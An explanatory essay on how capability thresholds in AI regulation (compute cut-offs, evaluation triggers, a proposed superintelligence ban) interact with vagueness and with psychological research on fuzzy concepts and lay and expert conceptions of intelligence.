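# Fuzzy concepts of intelligence and capability thresholds in AI regulation

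## What is a capability threshold, and why does the meaning of "intelligence" matter to it?

A capability threshold is a level of AI capability, or a measurable stand-in for it, at which legal duties or company commitments begin. A developer whose model crosses the threshold may have to run safety tests, report to a regulator, tighten security around the model, or stop altogether. The European Union and California have put such thresholds into law, the leading AI companies have put them into their safety policies, and two members of the US Congress have proposed one that would ban a whole class of systems.

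Some thresholds refer directly to intelligence. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that matches people across most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence means one that exceeds them. Intelligence seems to come in degrees. A chimpanzee has more of it than a chicken, and there is no obvious point on that scale where general intelligence begins. A legal duty, by contrast, either binds a company on a given day or doesn't. Whether lawmakers can sensibly base such a duty on intelligence depends a good deal on what kind of word "intelligence" is.

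### How a threshold works

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule. The regulator compares some quantity with a fixed value, and whoever exceeds the value faces more scrutiny. The European Union's AI Act has a rule like this for general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. The quantity is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, and the value is 10^25. The law presumes that a model above this value poses systemic risk. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the resulting duties include assessing and reducing that risk and reporting serious incidents.

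Somebody also has to decide whether a particular model has crossed the threshold. It may be the developer, a regulator, an outside auditor or, once something has gone wrong, a judge. Who decides can determine whether the law works. The California Report cites earlier AI policy in New York, which left companies to judge for themselves whether it applied to them. The result was widespread "null compliance", meaning that few companies did anything.

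A capability threshold can produce two kinds of error, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent audits of the leading developers, describes. A false positive puts a burdensome audit on a company whose real risk is low, and a false negative leaves a dangerous system with little or no scrutiny. Lowering the threshold produces fewer false negatives but more false positives, and raising it does the reverse, so the right threshold depends on how much harm each error does. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) from the research organisation RAND, makes the same point about timing: the appropriate trigger depends on the harm of acting too early compared with the harm of acting too late. An unnecessary incident report wastes some paperwork, but an unnecessary prison sentence is far more serious, and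 at least one proposed AI threshold carries prison sentences.

### Three families of trigger

That proposal, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026, is a concept trigger because its text names the property that worries its drafters. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence as a system whose capabilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A new federal agency would enforce the ban, and individuals who broke it could face up to twenty years in prison. To apply the first half of the definition, an official would have to decide what counts as matching human performance and what range of domains or tasks counts as broad.

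A proxy trigger avoids such questions by using a measurable quantity in place of the property that matters. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on transparency at frontier AI companies, uses the amount of computation spent on training. It defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, counting any later fine-tuning, and a revenue test separates the "large" developers from the rest (Adams, Bogen and colleagues, 2026, *Defining Technologies of our Time*). The state attorney general can enforce this without taking a position on intelligence. The definition still depends on wording, though, because a foundation model must have a "broad data set", "generality of output" and a "wide range of distinctive tasks", and Adams and colleagues expect arguments over all of them.

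Evaluation triggers depend on test results for specific abilities. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a safety policy that requires stronger security and deployment controls for certain capabilities. These policies are based on particular dangers, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, rather than on general intelligence. Sarma and colleagues explain that this is because a system could fall well short of AGI, on anyone's definition, and still be dangerous in one of those fields.

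The families also differ in when anyone can know whether a model crosses the threshold. The California Report observes that a developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but can't get test results until the model exists. A duty about how to train a model is of little use if the developer learns only afterwards that it applied. A ban on developing superintelligence has a similar problem, because a company would need to predict before building its next model that it will count as superintelligent.

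### Vagueness, ambiguity and noise

People who complain that "intelligence" is too fuzzy for law may have any of three complaints in mind, and the cures are different.

One is vagueness. A vague term has borderline cases, to which it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply, and no further fact would settle them. The usual example is "tall". The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a man of 180 cm. There is no absolute answer to whether he is tall, and measuring him to the nearest millimetre won't supply one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vagueness gives the example of cutting one head off a two-headed man. You may know everything about what happened and still not know whether to call it decapitation.

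A word is ambiguous when it has separate meanings. "Bat" can mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment, and the ambiguity ends once the speaker says which. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science contrasts the unrelated meanings of "bat" with the precise things "tall" might mean (over 185 cm, over 186 cm), which are very close together. AGI falls somewhere between, because its meanings are related but can be far apart. Some writers use it for a system that can do most economically valuable work, and others for one that sets and pursues its own goals. Sarma and colleagues report that when a survey asked AI researchers for dates, the median answer was 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence" and 2116 for "full automation of labor", a difference of 69 years between phrases that a casual reader might think mean the same thing. In policy exercises in 2024, participants recommended very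 different measures depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

Another problem is measurement noise. Suppose a law applies to people "taller than 185 cm" and the only ruler is inaccurate. The term is now precise, but officials will still misclassify people near the line. AI tests can be inaccurate too. For instance, a model may have seen the test questions during training, in which case its score overstates its ability. In both cases there is a correct answer, and a better test would measure it more accurately.

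A drafter can remove ambiguity by choosing one meaning, and testers can reduce noise by building better tests, but neither step removes vagueness. For example, the Sanders and Casar summary defines superintelligence using the word "broad". Even with perfect test results for every task, two reasonable officials could disagree about whether a model's range was broad enough. Only stipulating a line would settle this completely, and people would then ask why it was drawn there.

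### The heap

The oldest argument about vague terms is usually credited to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC. One grain of wheat does not make a heap. If one grain doesn't, two don't, and if two don't, three don't. Repeating this step leads to the absurd conclusion that a million grains do not make a heap.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) lists what the puzzle needs: an ordered series of cases, neighbours that differ only slightly, and a term that is true at one end and false at the other. AI models can supply all of this. Imagine ten thousand of them in a row. Model 1 can finish a sentence and do little else. Model 10,000 outperforms the best human experts at every cognitive task. Each model is better than the one before it, but by so little that no tester could tell the two apart. Now reason as follows:

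1. Model 1 is not superintelligent.
2. If a model is not superintelligent, the next one isn't either, because so small an improvement cannot make the difference.
3. Therefore Model 10,000 is not superintelligent.

The conclusion is plainly false. The same reasoning, applied from the top of the row to the bottom, implies that Model 1 is superintelligent.

Most philosophers who work on vagueness think the argument contains a mistake, though they disagree about where. Epistemicists hold that step 2 is false for one particular pair of models, so there is a first superintelligent model in the row, but nobody can ever find out which it is. Others hold that there is no fact about which model comes first. The dispute makes almost no practical difference to a developer who wants to stay within the law, because on either view the developer can't find out where the boundary is.

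In practice, a regulator who approves each new release because it is barely better than the last one will end up approving Model 10,000. But Model 1 and Model 10,000 remain clear cases however long people argue about the models in between, so the puzzle does not show that the two ends of the row are alike.

Real models are harder to handle than this because they don't fall on a single scale. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives "intelligent" as an example of a word that is vague in several dimensions, since it doesn't specify which qualities matter or how to add them up. AI abilities may also stay uneven, excellent in some fields and poor in others. Two people could therefore agree on every test result and still rank the models differently.

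### The argument against drawing the line

The case that vagueness defeats these thresholds goes like this:

1. Intelligence is graded, and there is no sharp point at which general intelligence or superintelligence begins.
2. A legal trigger is all or nothing.
3. So any line that a trigger draws through intelligence is either arbitrary (it picks a point no better than its neighbours) or unclear (it picks no point and leaves people to guess).
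4. A trigger whose line is arbitrary or unclear fails.
5. So a trigger that rests on intelligence fails.

Premise 1 is largely a matter of psychology, since it depends on how concepts without sharp boundaries work and whether intelligence is one of them. Premise 2 can be challenged, even though it looks like a truism, because a threshold might be built so that duties rise in steps instead of arriving all at once. Step 3 would fail if a published definition of AGI gave a usable line, or if a statute could remove the problem by defining its own terms.

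The argument depends mostly on premise 4, which conflates lack of clarity with arbitrariness, even though an arbitrary line can be perfectly clear. Courts decide how unclear a law can be and still be valid. Their rulings on vague statutes are relevant here, as is the experience of judges who had to draw a line through human intelligence, and the proposed superintelligence ban is a current test case. It is less clear whether the conclusion extends to thresholds based on training compute or capability evaluations. The argument might not apply at all to a trigger that never mentions intelligence, or the same problem might arise when somebody has to choose the number.

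### The reply from ordinary law

Legislators routinely set sharp cutoffs on things that vary by degree. People don't mature overnight when they turn 18. Driving at 66 mph is hardly more dangerous than driving at 65, and a driver just under the legal blood alcohol limit is about as impaired as one just over it. The California Report gives less familiar examples. American businesses with under $500,000 in annual revenue are exempt from certain federal recordkeeping requirements. Banks with at least $250 billion in assets get extra supervision as "systemically important", although no one thinks a bank becomes dangerous exactly at that size. Children's products may contain up to 100 parts per million of lead. The report accepts that most risks vary continuously while thresholds set discrete boundaries, but it still regards thresholds as a standard tool and recommends ways to choose good ones.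 One can therefore grant the first two premises and deny the fourth, because the line has to go somewhere, and a clear but slightly arbitrary line is often much better than none.

When no number is suitable, legislators can use a standard instead of a rule. A rule fixes its content in advance (65 mph), while a standard leaves the content to later judgment (a reasonable speed). "Reasonable" is very vague, but drivers cope with it because most driving is either clearly reasonable or clearly unreasonable. Similarly, a system that beats every human expert at everything is superintelligent, even if no one can say where superintelligence began. If vagueness were enough to defeat a legal threshold, it would also defeat the voting age and the speed limit.

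This is a good reply to the argument as it stands, but the everyday examples support proxy triggers more than concept triggers. Age, speed and blood alcohol can be measured cheaply in agreed units, and each stands in for something fuzzier: maturity, dangerous driving and drunkenness. Legislators set a limit on blood alcohol, which tracks drunkenness closely enough. The examples therefore support a proxy trigger only if some quantity tracks dangerous capability about as well as blood alcohol tracks impairment. The California Report finds training compute a weak predictor of risk, partly because compute does not reflect how people distribute and use a model. A concept trigger has to rely instead on the precedent of "reasonable speed", and driving at an unreasonable speed does not usually carry a twenty-year prison sentence.

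## How do concepts without sharp edges work?

Psychologists learned most of what they know about fuzzy concepts by studying everyday categories such as furniture, fruit and vehicles. Ulric Neisser and Robert Sternberg later applied the same ideas to intelligence, but the ideas are easier to judge using the everyday categories. Some of the most famous experiments show less about the edges of concepts than they first seemed to.

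### Definitions and family resemblance

On the classical view, a concept is a definition made up of conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient. Hampton (2024), in *Varieties of Natural Concepts*, gives an example from serving on a London jury. To convict someone of receiving stolen goods, the jurors had to be sure that the accused possessed the property, that someone had stolen it, and that the accused knew it was stolen. These three conditions were enough to convict, but the jurors had to acquit if any one of them failed. Every case that met all three was equally a case of receiving.

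The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein (1953) argued that many ordinary words apply to things that have no single feature in common. Chess has a winner, for example, but a child's game of bouncing a ball off a wall doesn't. He suggested that games are connected by a family resemblance, in the way that one cousin has the family nose and another the family chin. *Family Resemblances* (Rosch and Mervis, 1975) illustrates this pattern with four items whose features are AB, BC, CD and DE. Each item shares a feature with its neighbours, but no feature belongs to all four, and the first and last items share none.

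A word can have a definition and still lack a sharp edge, as Laurence and Margolis (1999) point out in *Concepts and Cognitive Science*. A "black cat" is by definition a cat that is black, but an animal somewhere between grey and black is a borderline case. The definition is as vague as its parts. Similarly, a juror can know the three conditions for stolen goods by heart and still wonder whether somebody who strongly suspected a theft "knew" about it.

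### What Rosch and Mervis measured

Eleanor Rosch and Carolyn Mervis were the first to test whether everyday categories have a family resemblance structure. They studied six categories, which were furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing. For each, they chose 20 items ranging from excellent examples to very poor ones. The furniture list began with "chair" and ended with "telephone". Each of 400 students saw six items, one per category, and had 90 seconds per item to list its attributes.

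Rosch and Mervis then gave every attribute a weight equal to the number of items in the category that had it. If 12 of the 20 pieces of furniture had legs, "has legs" had a weight of 12. An item's family resemblance score was the sum of its attributes' weights, so a high score meant it had a lot in common with the rest of the category.

Other students had already rated each item's typicality, meaning how good an example of its category it was. The two rankings matched closely, with correlations from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons, where 1 would be a perfect match. The items people consider good examples of a weapon, for instance, tend to be those that have the most in common with other weapons.

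Four of the categories had only one feature common to every member, and two had none. The one for fruit was "you eat it", which is also true of bread. But the five most typical vehicles shared 36 attributes, while the five least typical shared only two. People who heard about the results still insisted that all members of a category must share many features, even when they couldn't name one without a counterexample. Rosch and Mervis think these people had the most typical members in mind, which do share many features.

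Since a correlation can't establish what causes what, the pair also taught students artificial categories made of letter strings. In one experiment, they took strings that earlier students had found equally typical and added a rival category that used some of the same letters. The strings that overlapped least with the rival now got an average typicality rating of 5.3, and those that overlapped most got 1.8. So how typical an item seems depends partly on how much it has in common with members of other categories.

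### A formula for membership

The usual explanation of these results is that people carry a prototype, a mental summary of a category's typical features, and compare new things with it. Hampton (1998), in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, breaks the model into a set of attributes, a measure of similarity and a threshold. In its simplest form:

S(x) = w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + … + wₙfₙ(x)

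x is a member if S(x) ≥ c

Here f₁(x) is 1 if the thing has feature 1 and 0 if it doesn't, w₁ is how much that feature matters, and c is the cut-off.

Suppose Ann and Ben both judge whether something is a vehicle by four features, and each divides ten points among those features. Ann gives 4 to carrying people, 3 to wheels, 2 to steering and 1 to a motor. Ben gives 3 to carrying people, 1 to wheels, 2 to steering and 4 to a motor. Both use a cut-off of 6.

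| Thing | Features it has | Ann's score | Ben's score | Is it a vehicle? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | all four | 10 | 10 | both say yes |
| Bicycle | carries people, wheels, steering | 9 | 6 | both say yes |
| Sledge | carries people, steering | 6 | 5 | only Ann says yes |
| Lift | carries people, motor | 5 | 7 | only Ben says yes |
| Lamp | none | 0 | 0 | both say no |

Ann and Ben agree on every fact about the sledge and the lift, so inspecting either one more closely won't settle their disagreement. A different cut-off can also make them disagree. If Ben adopts Ann's weights but sets his cut-off at 7, they disagree only about the sledge. The car scores ten and the lamp scores zero however anyone divides the points, so any cut-off above zero and no higher than ten includes the car and excludes the lamp.

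*Concepts as Prototypes*, by Hampton, describes a study that gives some direct evidence that weights shift like this. People ranked category members by typicality, then ranked them again a week later. If the weights drift, the best examples should keep their places better, because they have nearly all the features. Items among the top four kept their exact rank 33% of the time, compared with 27% for the bottom four. The difference is small but in the predicted direction.

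Once somebody fixes the weights and the cut-off in the formula, every item is either in or out. Ordinary words are fuzzy because nobody has fixed their weights and cut-offs. Psychiatrists have done so for some of their terms. Hampton notes that the 1994 edition of the American diagnostic manual deliberately adopted prototype definitions, under which a patient may qualify for a diagnosis by having a certain number of the listed symptoms for a certain time. Patients with the same diagnosis need not all share any one symptom, but the required number and duration still determine who qualifies.

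### Are bookends furniture?

Rosch and Mervis asked how good an example each item was, but a law must determine whether something belongs in the category at all. In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) asked thirty Princeton undergraduates to judge membership, yes or no, for 540 pairs such as "apple" and "fruit", and to repeat the judgments in a second session. A separate group of 24 rated typicality.

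The students agreed that a chair is furniture and that a cucumber isn't, and they gave the same answers both times. With items of middling typicality, such as bookends, they disagreed with one another and often with their earlier answers. According to Hampton's account of the study, people changed their minds about such items as much as 25% of the time within a few weeks. The textbook chapter *Nature of Categories* describes a similar result from Hampton's own early work, which found no obvious break between members and non-members. Sinks barely counted as kitchen utensils, and sponges fell just short. Seaweed barely counted as a vegetable, and tomatoes fell just short.

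Ignorance explains some of this, but not most of it. Few people know whether a euglena (a single-celled organism) is an animal, but everyone is familiar with women, and "woman" was also a borderline case of "animal". In a later study, Hampton let people answer "intermediate" and asked those who did to explain why. The most common reason, at 31%, was that the answer depended on whether the category was taken broadly or narrowly. Not knowing enough about the item came second, at 25%.

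Hampton (2007), in *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness*, warns against concluding that chess is a sport to degree 0.6 if 60% of people say it is a sport. Perhaps 60% firmly believe it and 40% firmly disagree, or perhaps everyone is unsure and each person has a 60% chance of saying yes on a given day. The Princeton retest points to a mixture of the two, since people sometimes contradicted their own earlier answers, but less than they contradicted one another.

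A rule that adds a middle band for doubtful cases has two fuzzy edges instead of one. Hampton and a student, Bayo Aina, tested a middle option by asking one group to answer yes or no and another to choose between "definitely yes", "possibly" and "definitely no". A week later, 83% of the yes-or-no answers were the same, but only 73% of the answers with three options. Part of the drop reflects having more ways to change one's mind. At each boundary taken separately, 84% of answers stayed on the same side, so people were no better at telling what was "definitely" in than at telling what was in. Of the 28 participants, 27 switched at least one item from "definitely yes" to "definitely no" or the other way round.

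Raising the stakes didn't make people more consistent either. Hampton and two colleagues asked people to classify things as if their answers would decide how import taxes applied, or which subjects a science funding agency should cover. They were as inconsistent as people given no context. But the experiment changed only the purpose of the classification and didn't give people a legal definition to apply.

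### The trouble with odd numbers

Rating a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin doesn't show that it is more of a bird, though many psychologists took such ratings as evidence that membership comes in degrees. Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983) explained why in *What some concepts might not be*. They repeated Rosch's rating experiment with sport, vehicle, fruit and vegetable, and added four categories that seem to have exact definitions: odd number, even number, female and plane geometry figure. People rated some odd numbers as better examples than others. They were also quicker to confirm that the good examples belonged, which psychologists had also treated as a sign of family resemblance. In a third experiment, the researchers first asked new participants whether membership in each category was a matter of degree. The participants said that it was not for odd numbers, but still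 rated some odd numbers as better examples than others.

The category "odd number" has no borderline cases, yet people rate some odd numbers as more typical than others. Smooth typicality ratings are therefore compatible with a sharp edge, and Rosch and Mervis's strong correlations can't by themselves show that "weapon" has a fuzzy one. Showing graded membership, meaning that a thing belongs to a category to a degree, requires separate evidence.

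The Princeton experiment looks much safer because it asked about membership, but disagreement about membership can also be plain error. *The difficulties of executing simple algorithms* (2013) reports that some educated adults classify 798 as an odd number, and many reject triangles whose sides all have different lengths, even when they can state the definition correctly. These errors seem similar to the disagreement about bookends, though on a smaller scale, because in both cases some people leave out a poor example.

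Dividing by two settles whether 798 is even, but nothing comparable seems to settle the question about bookends. Kalish (1992), in *A Re-examination of Graded Membership in Animal and Artifact Categories*, used this difference as a test. Twenty students read about pairs of people arguing over an unusual object, for example whether a strange animal was a lizard, and said whether some fact would prove one side wrong or whether people could legitimately disagree. For categories like "triangle" and "even number", they almost always thought that one side had to be wrong. For words like "tall" and "friendly", they mostly accepted the disagreement. Animals and artifacts fell in between, with artifacts closer to words like "tall". For lizards, 42% accepted that people could disagree, compared with 20% for dogs.

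This is better evidence than typicality ratings, although the sample was small and it concerns people's beliefs about categories, which may be false. In pilot work, Kalish also noticed that many of those who accepted a disagreement about an animal thought the two sides might be using different criteria, such as its appearance and its biology. Such a disagreement would be closer to ambiguity than to vagueness, and choosing one criterion might settle it.

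Epistemicists, who believe that vague concepts have sharp boundaries we can't see, can still say that bookends either are or aren't furniture, just as 798 either is or isn't even, but that nobody has a method for settling the question about bookends. None of these experiments can refute them, and Hampton grants that prototypes in people's heads could coexist with precise meanings outside them.

### Hampton's reply

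Hampton concedes to Armstrong and colleagues that people asked to rank things will use whatever differences they can find. "John" is a more typical name for a British man than "Tyrone", presumably not because it resembles other names more. Hampton also doesn't claim that the prototype model covers terms with explicit definitions, such as "prime number" or "triangle". He applies it to most everyday concepts, for which nobody has managed to write such a definition.

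Hampton rejects the further inference that typicality and membership must have different psychological sources. The psychologists Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith had argued for that inference using birds. A robin and a penguin are both completely birds, they said, but the robin is more typical, so the two judgments must rest on different things. Hampton answers with the example of a piano. As someone plays the notes from left to right, nobody would call the lowest ones high, people start calling them high somewhere in the middle, and everyone does towards the top. Two notes near the top are both definitely high, even though one is higher. No one would infer from this that we use something other than pitch to decide which notes are high.

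On this threshold model, typicality keeps rising as similarity to the prototype rises. Degree of membership, M, stays at 0 until similarity reaches some lower limit L, climbs through a borderline region, and then stays at 1 above an upper limit H. One curve that Hampton suggests for the borderline region is:

M = 2[(S − L)/(H − L)]² in the lower half

M = 1 − 2[(H − S)/(H − L)]² in the upper half

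On a ten-point similarity scale with L at 4 and H at 8, a thing that scores 5 has a membership of 0.125, a 6 has 0.5, and a 7 has 0.875. A robin at 10 and a penguin at 9 both have a membership of 1, but the robin is more typical. People place the cut-off c differently from one another and from one occasion to the next, so M can naturally be read as the share of occasions on which c is low enough to include the thing. Hampton accepts that the limits L and H are themselves imprecise.

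The model fits the Princeton data well, though not perfectly. Hampton plotted 482 of the items, from 17 categories, with typicality on one axis and the share of yes answers on the other, and got the flat-steep-flat curve that the model predicts. In general, the less typical a borderline item was, the fewer people said it belonged to the category. In an earlier analysis, Hampton found systematic exceptions, including unfamiliar items and things whose appearance and underlying nature conflicted.

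Typicality ratings are useful evidence about a concept's edges when researchers can compare them with yes-or-no judgments about what belongs to it. From the ratings alone, a researcher can't tell whether a concept has fuzzy edges, as furniture does, or sharp ones, as odd numbers do.

### Stored examples and hidden causes

Exemplar accounts are one of the two main rivals to prototype accounts. They hold that people remember particular chairs and tables rather than a summary of each category, and classify a new object by its average similarity to what they remember. These accounts also predict borderline cases, since an object about equally similar to two sets of memories could be placed in either category. Hampton admits that they make much the same predictions about vagueness as prototype accounts. The fuzziness should disappear where the categories are very distinct, or where people have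 learned them very thoroughly.

Theory-based accounts hold that people classify things by what explains their features. The psychologist Lance Rips described a bird-like creature that came to look like an insect after exposure to hazardous chemicals. People judged it more similar to an insect but more likely to be a bird. Hampton acknowledges that moving a threshold can't explain this result, but replies that similarity can include hidden features, such as parentage, as well as looks. Other evidence suggests that people rely on hidden causes less consistently than the theory implies. Hampton described an animal that had two zebra parents but looked and behaved just like a horse after a special diet. Only a third of people said it was really a zebra.

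On their own, these accounts don't clearly predict borderline cases. If a single hidden cause decided membership, a doubtful case would usually be one that nobody had investigated properly. A chemist, for example, can find out whether a yellow lump is gold. Borderline cases can arise if the cause comes in degrees, or if people weigh several causes and surface features together. Hampton argues that in the second case the theory looks a lot like a prototype again. For intelligence, then, much depends on whether something underlying the various abilities could settle doubtful cases, as chemical composition does for gold.

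## Is intelligence one of these concepts?

Ulric Neisser thought that it was. In *The Concept of Intelligence* (1979), Neisser took what Rosch had found about everyday objects and applied it to the phrase "intelligent person". As Sternberg (1985), in *Implicit Theories of Intelligence, Creativity, and Wisdom*, summarises the view, people carry a prototype of an intelligent person in their heads, and they call others intelligent to the extent that they resemble it. The argument is roughly this:

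1. Many features count towards being an intelligent person, such as reasoning well, speaking fluently and knowing a lot.
2. No single feature is necessary, and none is enough alone.
3. So two people can both be very intelligent and have few of these features in common, because they resemble the prototype in different ways.
4. So no single quality makes people intelligent. Being intelligent is just being similar enough to an imagined person.

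Step 4 does not follow from step 3. People recognised gold by its colour and weight long before anyone knew that gold atoms have 79 protons. They could likewise recognise intelligence by resemblance even if one hidden quality produced most of the features, and many psychologists who study IQ believe that one does. But the earlier steps are about what people mean by "intelligent", so researchers can test them by asking people.

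### Asking people at a railway station

The best-known test is a set of three experiments that the Yale psychologist Robert Sternberg ran with Conway, Ketron and Bernstein. *People's Conceptions of Intelligence* (Sternberg, 1980) describes them, and the team published them as a journal article in 1981. In the first, the team asked people studying in a college library, entering a supermarket or waiting for trains to list behaviours typical of intelligence or of unintelligence. In the second, experts on intelligence and ordinary adults rated those behaviours, for example by how characteristic each was of an ideally intelligent person. The ordinary adults also rated themselves and took an IQ test. In the third, people read descriptions of fictitious characters and judged how intelligent they were.

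The laypeople's ratings fell into three groups: practical problem-solving (such as "reasons logically and well"), verbal ability ("converses well") and social competence, which included admitting mistakes and taking an interest in the world at large. The experts' prototype was "quite similar" overall. Buckley, Hyland and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Prototypical Definitions of Intelligent Engineers*, list its three parts as verbal intelligence, problem-solving ability and practical intelligence, so the main difference is that laypeople put social skills in a separate group. The three groups may not be very distinct. Coane, Cipollini and colleagues (2023), in *Lay Definitions of Intelligence, Knowledge, and Memory*, mention a later study in which laypeople clearly separated intelligent from unintelligent behaviour but hardly distinguished between kinds of intelligent behaviour.

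Sternberg's team also measured how closely each person matched the prototype, by correlating the person's self-ratings with the ratings of the ideal. This closeness correlated 0.52 with IQ. Sternberg repeated the exercise for the 1985 paper with 30 adults from the New Haven area and a different, nonverbal test, and got 0.48. A correlation of about 0.5 means one measure accounts for roughly a quarter of the variation in the other. With only 30 people in the 1985 sample, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.7, and people's poor judgment of themselves probably weakened the link. Still, the two results suggest that the everyday idea of intelligence overlaps with what IQ tests measure but also includes much that they don't.

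These experiments support Neisser's claim that many features count. They provide much less evidence about whether the concept has a fuzzy edge. People asked to describe an ideally intelligent person can do so whatever kind of concept intelligence is, just as Armstrong's participants could pick out particularly good odd numbers.

How people use the word is better evidence. Someone can be "very intelligent" or "more intelligent than her brother", but the number seven can't be "very odd". In this respect "intelligent" is like "tall" and "friendly". Kalish's students mostly accepted that two people could disagree about whether those words applied without either being wrong. Curry (2021) argues in *Street Smarts* that calling someone intelligent is always a comparison, since smart people solve intellectual problems better than most of their peers. The standard therefore depends on the peer group.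 An intelligent ten-year-old may solve fewer problems than an adult whom nobody would call intelligent, just as a tall ten-year-old is shorter than most adults.

### Whose prototype?

Ideals of intelligence differ between groups, even within a single country. In the 1985 study, Sternberg asked professors and laypeople to rate behaviours for intelligence, creativity and wisdom. Laypeople's ratings for intelligence correlated much more strongly with their ratings for wisdom (0.75) than with those for creativity (0.33). Among philosophy professors, the correlation was stronger for creativity (0.56) than for wisdom (0.42). Each group rated a different list of behaviours, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable between groups.

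Larger differences appear between cultures. Sternberg and Kaufman (1998), in *Human Abilities*, review a long list of them:

- In Taiwan, one study found five parts to people's idea of intelligence. They included a general cognitive ability, but also knowing when to assert oneself intellectually and when to hold back.
- Chinese students considered memory for facts important to intelligence, while Australian students thought it trivial.
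- Chewa adults in Zambia emphasised social responsibility, cooperativeness and obedience.
- In Zimbabwe, the word for intelligence, *ngware*, means being prudent and cautious, particularly in social relationships.

These prototypes can have practical consequences. In San Jose, California, Latino parents tended to emphasise social skills when describing intelligence, while Asian and Anglo parents and the schoolteachers emphasised cognitive skills more. The closer a group of parents was to the teachers' view, the better that group's children did at school, without exception. In Usenge, a Kenyan village where nearly all the children have parasitic infections, Curry reports that many families don't much value formal schooling but do value knowing which herbs treat which illness. Children who knew more about the herbs did no better on a test of abstract reasoning and did worse on a test of English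 vocabulary.

Some of the evidence that intelligence means something different everywhere is weaker than it looks. Sternberg and Kaufman note that two studies of Chinese conceptions disagreed, perhaps because of their methods or the people they sampled. Translation may also explain some of the differences. If *ngware* means prudence, then perhaps the dictionary has paired two words that mean different things, and people in Zimbabwe don't have a different prototype of intelligence. The difference would then be an ambiguity, which a drafter can remove.

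Researchers have found some notion of intelligence in every culture they have studied, and Curry thinks these notions all involve being comparatively good at solving problems that the speaker thinks are worth solving. If that is right, people who disagree about which problems are worth solving can disagree about who is intelligent even when they know all the same facts.

### Are language models intelligent?

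Researchers who work on AI and the mind ought to be better placed than railway passengers to say whether a computer program is intelligent. Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025), in *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, collected complete answers from 303 of them between November 2024 and January 2025. Most were academics in Europe and North America, in fields such as language processing, machine learning and neuroscience. The survey offered ten possible criteria, each with a short definition, and asked which ones mattered to the respondent's own use of "intelligence" and which ones current language models lacked. Seven of the ten were:

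| Criterion | Important to intelligence | Lacking in language models |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | 86% | 54% |
| Adaptability | 83% | 55% |
| Reasoning | 83% | 59% |
| Knowledge acquisition | 79% | 44% |
| Problem solving | 74% | 32% |
| Planning | 70% | 58% |
| Embodiment | 23% | 53% |

The agreement on the top three was impressive and held across fields and career stages. It also fits what experts have said for a century. When a journal asked psychologists to define intelligence in 1921, one of the 14 replies was the "ability to adapt oneself adequately to relatively new situations in life".

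Respondents agreed on the criteria but disagreed about whether current language models were intelligent. Only 29% said they were. About 56% of students said yes, compared with about 23% of senior researchers. People whose goal was to build intelligent technology were also more likely to say yes. When Højer and colleagues asked about future systems based on similar technology, about 40% expected them to be intelligent.

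Part of this disagreement is probably factual, although it looks like the one over bookends. Respondents disagreed about whether the models could reason and generalise, and better tests might settle some of that. The rest could come from different weights or cut-offs, as with Ann and Ben and the sledge. The survey can't separate these explanations. It defines generalisation as "successfully handling new types of data and situations", but doesn't specify how new or how successfully, so a dispute about whether a model generalises may itself be partly about words.

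Respondents also marked which living things and machines on a list they considered intelligent. Nearly everyone marked humans, and language models ranked between ants and amoebas. This ranking probably doesn't reflect the criteria in the table, because people don't usually credit ants with reasoning. Some respondents wrote that being alive or conscious mattered to them, and Højer and colleagues acknowledge that researchers may use the word differently for different kinds of thing. A person who applies one standard to insects and another to software is using the word in two senses, and asking more people won't reveal a single boundary for intelligence.

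The format of the questions limits the conclusions they support. Respondents could only tick a criterion or leave it blank, and some complained that intelligence is a spectrum. The embodiment results suggest that a blank didn't mean much, since 47% didn't tick embodiment as lacking even though a chatbot plainly has no body. Another 86 people started the survey but didn't finish, many of them leaving just after the questions about their background. Højer and colleagues take this as a sign that even interested researchers struggle to specify what they mean by intelligence, though people also abandon online surveys for unrelated reasons.

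The answers are also about two years old, and AI models have improved so much since then that the 29% figure is a poor guide to what researchers would say today. The 62% who thought no existing test measures intelligence adequately may be a less outdated figure, because it depends less directly on how good the models were. Only 37% supported the most popular option, tests of generalisation. An official who had to certify a system as generally intelligent would have had no test that most of these researchers accepted.

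### The case for a single quantity

Many psychologists would say that this attention to prototypes is misplaced, because what intelligence is may be a separate question from what people mean by the word, as it is for gold.

Their main evidence is that scores on different mental tests go together. People who do well at vocabulary tend to do well at puzzles and arithmetic too. In the early twentieth century, Charles Spearman proposed that a general factor, *g*, explains this pattern. In its simplest form the model is:

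score on a test = λ × g + an ability specific to that test

Here λ, the test's loading, is how strongly the test depends on *g*. If all scores are on a standard scale, and two tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 share nothing but *g*, their correlation should be 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Statisticians estimate the loadings by finding the values that best reproduce the correlations between many tests.

According to the university textbook *Intelligence, Education, & Motivational Development*, virtually all psychologists now accept a general factor of this kind. Curry doesn't think *g* is what ordinary people mean by intelligence, but grants that it is one of psychologists' best predictors of job performance and that IQ correlates with education and income. Researchers have tried to explain *g* by mental speed, working memory capacity, or the efficiency of certain brain networks.

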